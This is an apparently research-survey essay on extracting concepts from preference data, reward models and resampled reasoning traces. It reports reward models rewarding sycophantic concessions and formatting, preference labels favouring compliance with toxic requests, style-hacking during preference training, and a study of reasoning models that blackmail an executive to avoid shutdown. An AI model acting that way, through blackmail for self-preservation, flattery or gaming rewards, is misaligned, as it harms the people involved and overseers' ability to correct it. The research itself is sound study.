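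The sustainability result shows how a correct feature can mislead. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found answers that brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. For example, one user wanted help building a first website, and the rejected answer opened with the environmental impact of web hosting. The annotators were probably objecting to irrelevance, which depends on the prompt as well as the answer, but the feature describes only the answers. Simply adding the prompt to the embeddings doesn't solve this, since it did not consistently improve predictions.

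### Labels that researchers overruled

Refusals in LMArena are the clearest case where the answer labeled as preferred isn't the better one. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one answer declined a toxic request and the other complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard reward model test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the other questions stayed within the original model's margin of error. The same reversal changed the LMArena ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points.

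This intervention on the data shows that the feature identifies pairs that teach a model to disfavour refusals. But it required somebody to look at the concept and reject the signal that produced it, which people can do only for concepts they can already judge. That is a drawback in a replacement for AlphaZero's search. The chess researchers dropped pairs of nearly equal lines, but they never had to decide that the search had preferred the wrong line.

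The collections also contradict one another. Flippant jokes raise an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF, and LMArena's visitors like an informal tone that PRISM's annotators dislike. A vector fitted to one collection could therefore point the opposite way from a vector fitted to another. In chess, by contrast, whether a plan wins by force from a given position does not depend on who judges it.

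### Concepts that already have names

AlphaZero's concepts were interesting because people had no words for them. The procedure in *What's In My Human Feedback?* makes similar concepts harder to find, because it discards any feature that a language model can't describe well from a few examples. For LMArena, 22 of the 32 features passed this test. The other ten may be noise or mixtures of several ideas, but an unfamiliar concept would also fail the test. A dictionary of 32 features also favours common differences, so it is unlikely to include an idea that distinguishes the two answers in only one pair in a thousand.

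Movva and colleagues narrowed the search further by removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because they were studying subjective preferences. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether preference pairs would reveal anything about reasoning in the domains where it is easiest to recognise.

Other methods depend even more on existing vocabulary, because they begin by asking a language model for reasons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives a model one labelled pair at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice. It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests how often each principle leads a model to the original label, and keeps the best few as a "constitution".

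In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a set of human preferences, so that a model relying on its default preferences would nearly always be wrong. A constitution drawn from 65 of these pairs raised GPT-4o's agreement with the labels on other pairs from 27% to 66%. The method can evidently find principles in the data even when they conflict with the model's defaults. On real labels, it found a preference for long answers and numbered lists. In AlpacaEval, a dataset used to rank models, the principle of choosing the answer with a numbered list applied to only 12% of pairs, but it gave the right label for 73% of those. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show which principles the annotators used.

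Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features from each on five collections. Of the 50 features from their autoencoder, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, against 28 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. When both sets were in the same regression, 34 and 21 were significant, so each method finds something the other misses. The autoencoder found more specific features, including the preferences for Markdown and for unsafe answers on LMArena, which were both absent from the other method's principles. This modestly favours starting from numerical differences and naming them afterwards.

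Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a small set of preferences that would cover most of the rest. They asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from LMArena and obtained 4,469 distinct phrases. GPT-4o then grouped these phrases into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that occurred in at least 1% of the data. Clarity figured in 48% of the choices, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. Fifty people who looked at a sample of other people's choices picked GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time.

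The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the phrases, but they are broad, and one of them, clarity, includes 474 phrases. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this as covering 89% of the variation in people's preferences, but the figure doesn't measure how well the categories predict anyone's choices. Most of the categories would also be poor concepts in the AlphaZero researchers' sense, because they name a result, such as accuracy, without helping anyone achieve it.

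Methods that use no preference labels at the discovery stage also tend to find features people already know. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, had a language model propose features of texts and kept those that best helped a second model reconstruct the texts. Preference models built on these features matched or beat models built on a list written by experts. This is a success for automation, but the test was how well the features could replace an existing human list. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a search for dimensions that automated discovery overlooks, but the search relies on people's natural-language feedback, so it too depends on what people can put into words.

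### Subtracting the model's own activations

A defender of preference pairs can reply that most of these limits come from the embeddings and the labelling, and that neither is essential. Text embeddings come from a separate model, so they describe the data but cannot show what a language model computes when it reads or writes an answer. A researcher can instead run both answers through the language model and subtract one answer's activations from the other's, which is much closer to what the chess researchers did.

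Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, took this route with HH-RLHF. They trained dictionaries on the activations of two small language models and added a term that encourages some features to stay steady from one token to the next, as a passage's topic does but its grammar doesn't. They then compared each feature's average activity in chosen and rejected answers from the harmlessness part of the dataset. Features for crime, violence and physical intimacy were more active in the rejected answers, as one would hope, but so were features for legal language, quotations and transition words.

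The researchers traced these odd features to the pairs. Annotators often had to choose between a harmful answer and a useless one, and consistently chose the useless one. The chosen answer was frequently a single incoherent or irrelevant sentence, while the rejected one was longer, more formal and full of quotations. In such pairs, the contrast between chosen and rejected answers is nearly the opposite of the contrast between good and bad writing. A better dictionary makes this problem easier to see but can't correct the pairs. The dictionary still matters, since one trained without the steadiness term produced features for bicycle components and ecosystem dynamics, which were unrelated to the data.

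Researchers can also use a linear probe to look for a single direction of preference. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) recorded the activation at the last token of each answer and subtracted the rejected answer's from the chosen one's. They then trained a classifier to tell this difference from the same difference with its sign flipped. They did this at every layer of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, before and after training each model with six preference methods. The signal was strongest somewhat before or after the middle of the network.

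The comparison by Sinha and colleagues complicates the argument that preference training makes models represent what the pairs reward. Two of the methods made the difference between chosen and rejected answers easier for a probe to read, and two left it about the same. The other two, DPO and ORPO, made it harder to read in two of the three models. ORPO may simply have damaged them, since one of those models fell from 6.33 to 2.12 on a ten-point conversation test. But DPO slightly raised that model's score, so a preference direction can apparently become harder to find without the model getting worse at answering. All three models had already been through instruction training, and may have learned there much of what they could learn from the pairs. Sinha and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic because they did not intervene on any direction to test whether the model relies on it.

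One difference from chess remains even when using the model's own activations. AlphaZero's search produced both of the lines its network evaluated, whereas the answers in most preference datasets were written by other models or people. The model under study only reads these answers, and a feature that is active while it reads a good answer may not be involved when it writes one. Having the model write both answers would bring the experiment closer to the original, but would require collecting new labels.

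### Preference training through a fixed set of features

A more direct way to find out which features matter is to let the training process choose them. In Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, the language model itself stays frozen, and training changes only a small added network, called an adapter. At one layer, the adapter reads the activation $x$ and produces a list $v$ with an entry for every feature in an existing sparse autoencoder. A positive entry amplifies the feature, a negative one suppresses it, and most entries are zero. The autoencoder's decoder turns the list back into an activation, which is added to the original:

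$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \mathrm{Decoder}(v)$$

The researchers trained the adapter on preference pairs with a loss that falls as the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability per token than the rejected one. Everything the adapter learns passes through labelled features, so they could see what it changed. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and had a language model sort the features by their descriptions. The categories included "style", for features such as formatting and punctuation, and "alignment", for features related to concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety.

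In both models the adapter shifted activity towards style. The share of active features about style rose by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger, while the share about alignment fell by 44% and 54%. To test whether this mattered, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured how much the loss rose.

| | 2-billion model | 9-billion model |
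|---|---|---|
| Loss without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly six times as much in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking" and conclude that the adapter uses presentation as a proxy for quality. Their experiment changes the features and measures the effect, which a probe does not do, so it is better evidence of what drives success on the pairs than any method based on subtraction alone.

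The last row of the table qualifies that conclusion. When the researchers trained a new adapter for the larger model and prevented it from changing style features, the loss still fell to 2.62, achieving 96% of the original improvement. Changing style features was the easiest way to lower the loss in that model, but the adapter could also do so by other means. In the smaller model, the new adapter achieved only 70% of the original improvement. The sorting of features is also approximate, with agreement with human labels ranging from 0.45 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

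A more serious worry is that the adapters damaged the models so badly that they may not show what preference training does when it goes well. The larger model could barely write a coherent answer. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 76% to zero, and its win rate in a comparison of open-ended answers fell from 35% to 0.2%. Ordinary training of the whole model with the same loss preserved its mathematical ability. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushes style features to extremes, and barring those features did raise the win rate slightly, to 5.6%.

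*DSPA* (2026) provides some independent support for the general finding. It describes another method that uses preference data to steer sparse features in Gemma 2. The features it selects mostly concern conversational manner, such as tone, hedging and requests for clarification, and far fewer concern content than in a random sample. Both studies therefore find more features for manner than for content, but they differ on the kind of manner, because relatively few of the features in *DSPA* concern lists or code formatting. A separate experiment would be needed to test whether controlling for length and format leaves more features that concern content.

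Ferrao and colleagues fix the dictionary before training begins, so their method cannot discover a concept that emerges during training. They acknowledge this limitation, which is the main drawback for someone looking for new concepts. The method could still draw attention to a neglected concept already in the dictionary. In the larger model, just over half of the improvement remained when the researchers switched off the style and alignment features together, so that part must have come from features in neither category. The features that the adapter amplified most in that model include ones described as representing medical statistics, proper nouns and account verification, and it isn't yet obvious why any of these should make an answer more likely to be preferred.

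## Scores from reward models as the signal

A preference dataset covers only the answers that somebody compared. A reward model extends those judgements to answers nobody has seen. To build one, developers usually take a trained language model, remove the part that gives every possible next token a score, and replace it with a part that outputs a single number for the whole answer. They then train it on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

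$$\Pr(y^w \text{ preferred to } y^l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ the chosen answer, $y^l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 50% when the scores are equal, 88% when its score is 2 higher, and 98% when it is 4 higher.

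Like AlphaZero's value estimate, a reward model's score is a number computed in one pass through a network, and it is available for any answer, including one the model under study has just written. A researcher could sample a hundred answers to a prompt, pair the best with the worst and discard pairs with nearly equal scores, much as Schut and colleagues discarded lines of nearly equal value.

AlphaZero's value estimates the result of a game, while the gap between two reward scores estimates how predictably people choose between two answers. If nearly everyone prefers an answer with a friendly closing line, the gap is large even though the difference is trivial. Suppose instead that one of two proofs has a flaw that only one reader in ten notices, and the other nine choose at random. The sound proof wins 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2. A filter that removes near-ties would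 discard this pair, although it is a far better place to look for an unfamiliar idea than the pair that differs by a friendly closing line. Predicted preferences also depend only on differences between scores, so scores for answers to different prompts may not be comparable.

### Ranking a reward model's features

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked inside the reward model itself. They trained reward models from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 preference pairs concerning safety. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through the network, first on general web text and then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data. They ranked the features by

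$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

where $h_i^+$ is the total activity of feature $i$ over the chosen answers and $h_i^-$ its total over the rejected ones. The constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. The top feature scored 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active in chosen answers as in rejected ones. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating.

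To test these features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the pairs in which the chosen answer was most clearly safer. They reversed the labels on those pairs and trained new reward models. The table gives accuracy on a standard test after they reversed 5% of the labels.

| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
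| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Selected by reward score | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Selected by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Selecting pairs by the overall score damaged both abilities, while selecting them by features damaged only safety, so the features separate what the single score mixes together. The reverse experiment is less convincing because some of the gain could be noise. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy by 1.9 and 1.6 points, but reversing 0.5% of labels at random also raised it by 0.9 points in the smaller model.

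These results show that the features identify pairs that teach safety, but there is little evidence on whether the reward model uses them. Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one feature, associated with refusals and discouraging violence, by five. The reward model's scores for chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. They describe this test as preliminary, and it includes no comparison with other features.

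The feature descriptions can also be unreliable. GPT-4o described the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the feature is more active in the safer answers. The researchers list another feature among the unsafe ones, but its description is about avoiding violence and promoting respect. Both features probably respond to a topic, and their descriptions misstate the attitude towards it.

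### Building the score from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the features part of the score. Their model, SARM, cuts a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer and passes the last token's activation through a sparse autoencoder that they had already trained on general text. The score is a weighted sum of the feature activations $z_i$:

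$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i z_i$$

Anyone can therefore split a score into contributions from individual features. GPT-4o again described these features in words. For example, a feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one for harmful advice has a negative weight.

This transparency did not reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, while the best conventional model in the comparison scored 72.5 with about six times as many parameters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the learned dictionary helps overall. It did not help in mathematics, where the random layer scored 64.5 and the dictionary 63.9.

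One of the mathematical features suggests why. It has a positive weight, and GPT-4o described it as numerical calculation and problem-solving. Two of the texts that activate it appear to answer the same question about heating water, but one gives 2,496 joules and the other 2,508, so at most one is right. The feature seems to respond to the presence of a calculation, although it may activate more strongly when the calculation is correct.

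Zhang and colleagues also increased the weight of the feature most associated with safety. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else. Part of this result is guaranteed, since changing a weight cannot affect an answer in which the feature is inactive. But the experiment also shows that the feature is active mostly in the preferred answers to safety prompts, as a safety feature should be.

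*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) argues that dictionaries trained separately from the reward may contain features unrelated to preference, and proposes training several specialised scorers together with the reward instead. SARM partly avoids this problem because the layers below its dictionary continue to learn from the preference pairs. But this training may change how those layers use a feature, so SARM's features are not necessarily those of the original Llama model.

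*SparseRM* leaves the language model unchanged. It takes an existing sparse autoencoder and counts how often each feature is active at the last token of chosen and rejected answers. It keeps the 128 features most associated with chosen answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones, measures the model's activation along those 256 directions, and trains a small network to turn the 256 numbers into a score. The method needs only about a thousand preference pairs. The table shows how often the score ranked the right answer first for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

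| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The full activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions beat random ones by only 1.4 to 2.9 points. A few hundred arbitrary measurements of an activation evidently preserve most of what the network needs, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features are the concepts that matter. A second test, which used the scores to filter a model's own answers for further training, gives better evidence. On all three tasks, the trained models did 0.3 to 1.2 points better when the scores came from the selected directions rather than the full activation.

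*SparseRM* reports that four of the top ten features for truthfulness have some connection with judging statements. One responds to untrue remarks, another to negation, a third to jokes and the fourth to concluding statements. The paper reports no experiment that changes a feature to see whether the score changes too.

### Errors in the score

A search guided by a reward model will find whatever raises the score, including the model's mistakes. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on LessWrong, found many such mistakes in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They trained dictionaries of 32,000 features at six layers, estimated which features most affected the score, and then removed the top candidates one at a time. The model gave lower scores to web addresses, repeated text and the phrase "I don't know",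 and higher scores to exchanges of thanks. A correct answer also scored much higher once the assistant added that it had been wrong and the user was right. Removing the features for such concessions lowered the score, but not by enough to explain the whole effect.

Riggs thought a better model would have fewer silly features, which is plausible, but more recent reward models still have serious biases. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, all built on Llama 3.1 8B. The models chose the correct answer 46% of the time on average when it was in plain text and the wrong one had attractive formatting, and 88% of the time when the formatting favoured the correct answer.

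Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, and looked for features that responded strongly and consistently to the difference. Setting ten of these features to zero raised the 46% to 53% and lowered the 88% to 83%. Accuracy on answers with matching format fell by only one point, so the ten features mattered much more for format than for content. But the gap between the two conditions shrank only from 42 points to 30, so the rest must come from other features or other aspects of style. Subtracting the average activation difference between formatted and plain answers worked much worse, reducing overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, which suggests that averaging contrasts may not isolate a clean concept.

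Reward models can also change their ranking when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to replace the most influential words in both answers until the order reversed. In one strong reward model, a classifier using sparse features correctly identified 95% of test cases as altered or unaltered, against 51% for one using the raw activations. The better of two repair methods restored the right order in only 30% of the reworded pairs. Someone looking for concepts could avoid some of this instability by rewording both answers several times and keeping only pairs whose order never changes.

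Defenders of the approach can answer that finding errors is valuable in itself. Developers train language models to raise these scores, so they have good reason to know what earns a high score. But a commenter on the post by Riggs and Brinkmann asked whether sparse features do better than a simpler method: reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they share and testing the guess by editing the text. Riggs replied that an edit often changes several things at once, and that features can help separate them. This is a reasonable answer, but the post does not directly compare the two methods.

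### The judge and the model it judges

The features belong to the reward model, which helps an audit but is a problem for concept discovery in a language model, because the language model may not have them. AlphaZero used the same network to propose moves and evaluate positions, whereas a reward model is usually a separate network. Even when both start from the same language model, training can make their internal representations differ. Sun and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the original Llama model reconstructed the reward models' activations well in the first ten layers, but the errors grew by orders of magnitude in later ones. The same concepts could still be present in those later layers as different directions, but a researcher can't simply reuse a vector from one network in the other.

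The best approach is to use the reward model only to decide which of two answers is better, and to take the activations from the language model. *SparseRM* does something similar, since its features come from an unchanged language model. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest another option, a single model with one output for text and another for reward.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, proposed looking for the feedback inside the language model trained on it. In one task, they rewarded small models for writing positive film reviews. They prepared positive, neutral and negative versions of the same sentence and measured how far the model's activations for the positive and negative versions were from those for the neutral one. They trained probes to predict this distance and compared the predictions with the true reward. A weakness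 of the design is that a distance has no sign, so the researchers supplied the plus or minus themselves. A large distance shows that the model distinguishes the two sentences, but not that it favours the positive one.

### Merits that people miss

The reward model is trained on human judgments wherever the activations come from, so its scores share the main limit of human labels. Its training doesn't directly teach it to favour an answer whose merits people fail to see.

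A reward model can still do better than the individual people whose labels trained it. Suppose annotators choose the better answer 70% of the time on some kind of question, and their mistakes are independent. A reward model that learns this pattern perfectly always scores the better answer 0.85 higher, so it ranks every pair correctly. But if 70% of annotators share a misconception, it ranks every pair wrongly by the same margin. When an idea is unknown to humans, annotators' mistakes about it are more likely to be shared than independent.

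A reward model might also generalize from easy questions to hard ones. If it learned to score careful checking highly in arguments people can follow, it might do the same in arguments they can't. SAFER, SARM and SparseRM do not test this. A good test would use problems with known answers, collect the cases where the reward model disagrees with most annotators, and check which side is right.

### Scoring one step at a time

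A process reward model scores each step of a reasoning trace, so its scores are closer to the values AlphaZero assigns after each move. If three successive steps score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, the third is the one to examine. A researcher can sample other versions of that step from the same starting point and compare activations between the high-scoring and low-scoring ones.

The value of these scores depends on where the step labels come from. If people mark each step as good or bad, they may reject steps that are sound but strange. On problems with checkable answers, developers can instead label each step by how often continuations from it reach the correct answer. But this measures how well a particular model can continue from a step, so a good step that the model can't follow up would get a low score.

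## Branches of a reasoning trace as the contrast

Researchers can also stop a reasoning trace after any sentence, sample continuations from there, and use the share that succeed as the value of that point, without training a reward model. Of the substitutes for AlphaZero's search, this one is closest in structure, but it runs every continuation to the end, as older game programs did, instead of having a network evaluate the position.

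### The value of a point in a trace

Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its continuations from some prefix (the prompt and the trace so far). If the next sentence is A, the share rises to 80%, and if it is B, the share falls to 10%. The 40% is the average over possible next sentences, weighted by how often the model writes each one. If A and B are the only options, the model must write A about 43% of the time. It therefore writes the worse sentence more often, and a signal based on the model's own probabilities would rank B above A.

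A value $V$ estimated from $n$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/n}$. For 100 continuations, this is 4.9 percentage points at the prefix, 4 after A and 3 after B. The difference between A and B has a standard error of 5 points, so a gap of 70 points is far too large to be sampling error. Smaller gaps found by scanning a whole trace are less reliable, because sampling error alone would produce an apparent jump of nearly 20 points somewhere in a trace of 144 sentences whose value stays near 50% throughout. A researcher who finds a fork by scanning therefore needs new continuations to confirm it.

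Sampling 100 continuations at every sentence takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so a trace of that length would need about 14,400 continuations. If each is half as long as the full trace on average, that comes to 30 million tokens, or about 7,200 times the length of the original trace. Large forks take fewer samples to find, since even ten continuations per branch would put A and B more than four standard errors apart. A sensible plan is to scan with a few continuations per sentence and use the rest where the value seems to move.

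### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan and colleagues worked with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They define the importance of sentence $S_i$ as

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A\mid S_i)\,\big]$$

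Here $A$ is the final answer when the sentence stays, $T_i$ is the resampled sentence that replaces it, and $A'$ is the final answer after that replacement. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers.

The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements that differ in meaning. Without it, many replacements would express the same idea in other words, and an important sentence would seem to make little difference. The researchers embed both sentences and count them as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median for such pairs in their data. In the example above, with only right and wrong as outcomes, the importance of A is 0.38 when the comparison includes all replacements and 1.15 when it includes only B.

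The same formula gives B an importance of 1.36, so the harmful sentence looks slightly more important than the helpful one. The measure has no sign, and it also counts a shift from one wrong answer to another. It is good for finding forks, but the order of a contrast pair has to come from the plain difference in success rates.

Sentences that state a plan, and sentences that express doubt or go back on an earlier step, were consistently more important than those that recall facts or calculate. Plans made up 15.5% of sentences and doubts 14.0%, while calculations made up 32.7% and recalled facts 20.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The sample is small, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates are unreliable when fewer than ten replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence.

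In one example of a fork, the problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by counting four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The success rate declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. This eventually leads it to the correct answer of 19.

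An older method, which uses less compute, interrupts the trace and makes the model answer at once. It doesn't detect the role of sentence 13, because a plan doesn't help until the model has carried it out, and it ranks calculations as most important. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) proposes a forced-answer probe for choosing where to branch during training, and shows that the probe's share of the compute shrinks towards zero as traces get longer. The paper uses the value of answering now to approximate the value of continuing to reason. This approximation may be least accurate at the steps that matter most for concept discovery, since it would tend to undervalue plans.

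Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete one sentence at a time from a trace and measure how the probability of each later sentence changes, without any sampling. Explaining a single trace this way takes little compute, because the number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the trace's length. But the method never generates the other branch, so it provides no contrast.

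### Ideas that come back

A model that loses a sentence may write the same idea a few sentences later. The measured effect of removing it is then small even if the idea is essential. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by removing the idea repeatedly. They resample from the sentence, look for the closest match in the new text, and resample again from there if the match is close enough. The number of rounds an idea survives is its resilience. They then measure importance using only the continuations in which the idea never returns:

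$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid \forall j\ge i:\;T_j\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A\mid S_i)\,\big]$$

The test used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant faces shutdown and has found compromising information about the executive responsible. It covered 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Sentences about the assistant's own survival stopped returning after roughly one to four rounds of removal, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, which would shift a 50% chance by two to four percentage points. Planning sentences had a clearly larger effect. Under the original measure, every kind of sentence had been roughly equally important, so removing the ideas that returned changed the conclusion.

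The stricter condition also has a drawback, because continuations in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. For instance, they may tend to be shorter, which leaves fewer chances for the idea to return. Part of the measured effect could then come from those other differences.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether researchers could write the alternative sentence themselves. Sentences written by hand, or copied from other models or traces, mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the same model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. This is a good reason to sample both branches from the model under study, as AlphaZero's search did. The evidence is less clear in mathematics, where handwritten sentences left the next few lines of reasoning unchanged in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for the model's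 own sentences.

### From a fork to a concept vector

*Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* identify where in a reasoning trace a model makes a decision and what kind of sentence determines it, but neither extracts a concept. Knowing that sentence 13 is a plan doesn't explain what made the plan good, and people defined the category "planning" in advance.

The missing step is to compare activations, as Schut and colleagues did in chess. At a fork, a researcher would collect several sentences that lead to success and several that lead to failure, and run the model over the prefix followed by each. The researcher could then use the chess optimisation to fit a vector so that every good sentence scores above every bad one by a margin.

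It is probably better to read the activations at the end of the sentence where the branches diverge than at the point of divergence. At the last token of the prefix, the activations are identical in both branches, because a language model's activation at a token depends only on the text up to that token. At the first token that differs, much of the difference will reflect which word it is. Using several wordings on each side should cancel some of what is peculiar to one wording, and the filter for meaning from *Thought Anchors* could help sort the wordings into groups.

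Comparing branches of the same trace holds the problem and all the earlier text fixed, so differences in problem difficulty cannot produce the contrast. This is a large advantage over comparing whole traces, which may come from different problems. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports that successful and failed traces on competition problems occupy distinguishable regions of activation space, particularly in the middle and later stages of reasoning. But failed traces come disproportionately from hard problems, so a probe may be detecting difficulty. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from a trace's first four tokens. Its AUC was 0.849 across problems, close to the published figure, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, which is no better than guessing.

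Sentence type could still confound the result. Bogdan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise their eight sentence types from the model's last-layer activations, and it reached an F1 score of 0.71. If good branches begin with a plan more often, a vector fitted to success may actually represent planning. Two earlier papers produced vectors for sentence types. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) averages activations at and just before sentences of a given type, and *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) does something similar for backtracking. Both used GPT-4o to label sentences by type, regardless of whether the step helped. Finding out what makes backtracking useful would require contrasting backtracking that led to success with backtracking that didn't.

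Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) came closest to the missing step in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, although they were asking a different question. They had found that running a short block of a network's layers a second time can correct some wrong answers, and they wanted to know whether written reasoning has the same effect. They sampled traces that share every token up to some point, then compared internal states at the first token where a successful and an unsuccessful continuation differ. One experiment used 213 of these branch points from 32 questions.

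The effect of a helpful extra pass appeared in the traces, but it was no stronger in the successful ones. The difference in cosine similarity was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.014. The direction from wrong to right branches was also almost exactly at right angles to the direction from harmful to helpful extra passes. This negative result covers only one effect, measured one token after the fork. The difference between right and wrong branches could still contain a concept of its own, perhaps a few tokens later.

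Branches of a reasoning trace also differ from lines in chess in a way that better measurement won't remove. AlphaZero's search preferred a line because it evaluated that line as better, whereas a language model writes A in one sample and B in another because tokens are sampled at random. The contrast shows how a good continuation differs from a bad one, but the network may not represent why A is better. If a vector from this contrast also ranked the branches correctly at forks in other problems, that would be some evidence that the network does.

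### Tree search over written reasoning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a real tree search on a language model in *Learning from Contrasts*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model explore each of about 15,000 mathematics problems by MCTS, with up to three possible next steps at each point and a maximum depth of 16. A path scored 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

From each tree, Liu and colleagues chose the shortest correct path as the better line. They sampled wrong paths with probability proportional to visit count, so that the contrast would favour mistakes that had looked promising during the search. Schut and colleagues preferred often-visited rejected lines in their themed chess puzzles for similar reasons. But Liu and colleagues' counts come from far fewer simulations, ten per problem compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 per move. Liu and colleagues also paired some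 correct paths with longer correct ones to capture differences in efficiency.

A stronger language model, GPT-5 mini, then read each pair to find the step where the wrong path departs from the right one, explained what went wrong, and wrote a new solution that avoids the mistake. The researchers kept the solution if its final answer was correct. For a problem about a triangular board, the new solution includes a warning against multiplying factorials as if the board were rectangular.

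Liu and colleagues trained other models on these solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 of them averaged 50.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. The same model averaged 48.3% when trained on 590,000 solutions that the usual method had selected for correctness. The following variants, all with 30,000 examples, show how much the contrast contributed.

| Training text | Average score |
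|---|---|
| Correct paths straight from the search | 47.7% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 mini without a wrong path to compare | 47.5% |
| Rewritten with a randomly chosen contrast | 48.3% |
| Rewritten with wrong paths chosen by visit count | 50.4% |

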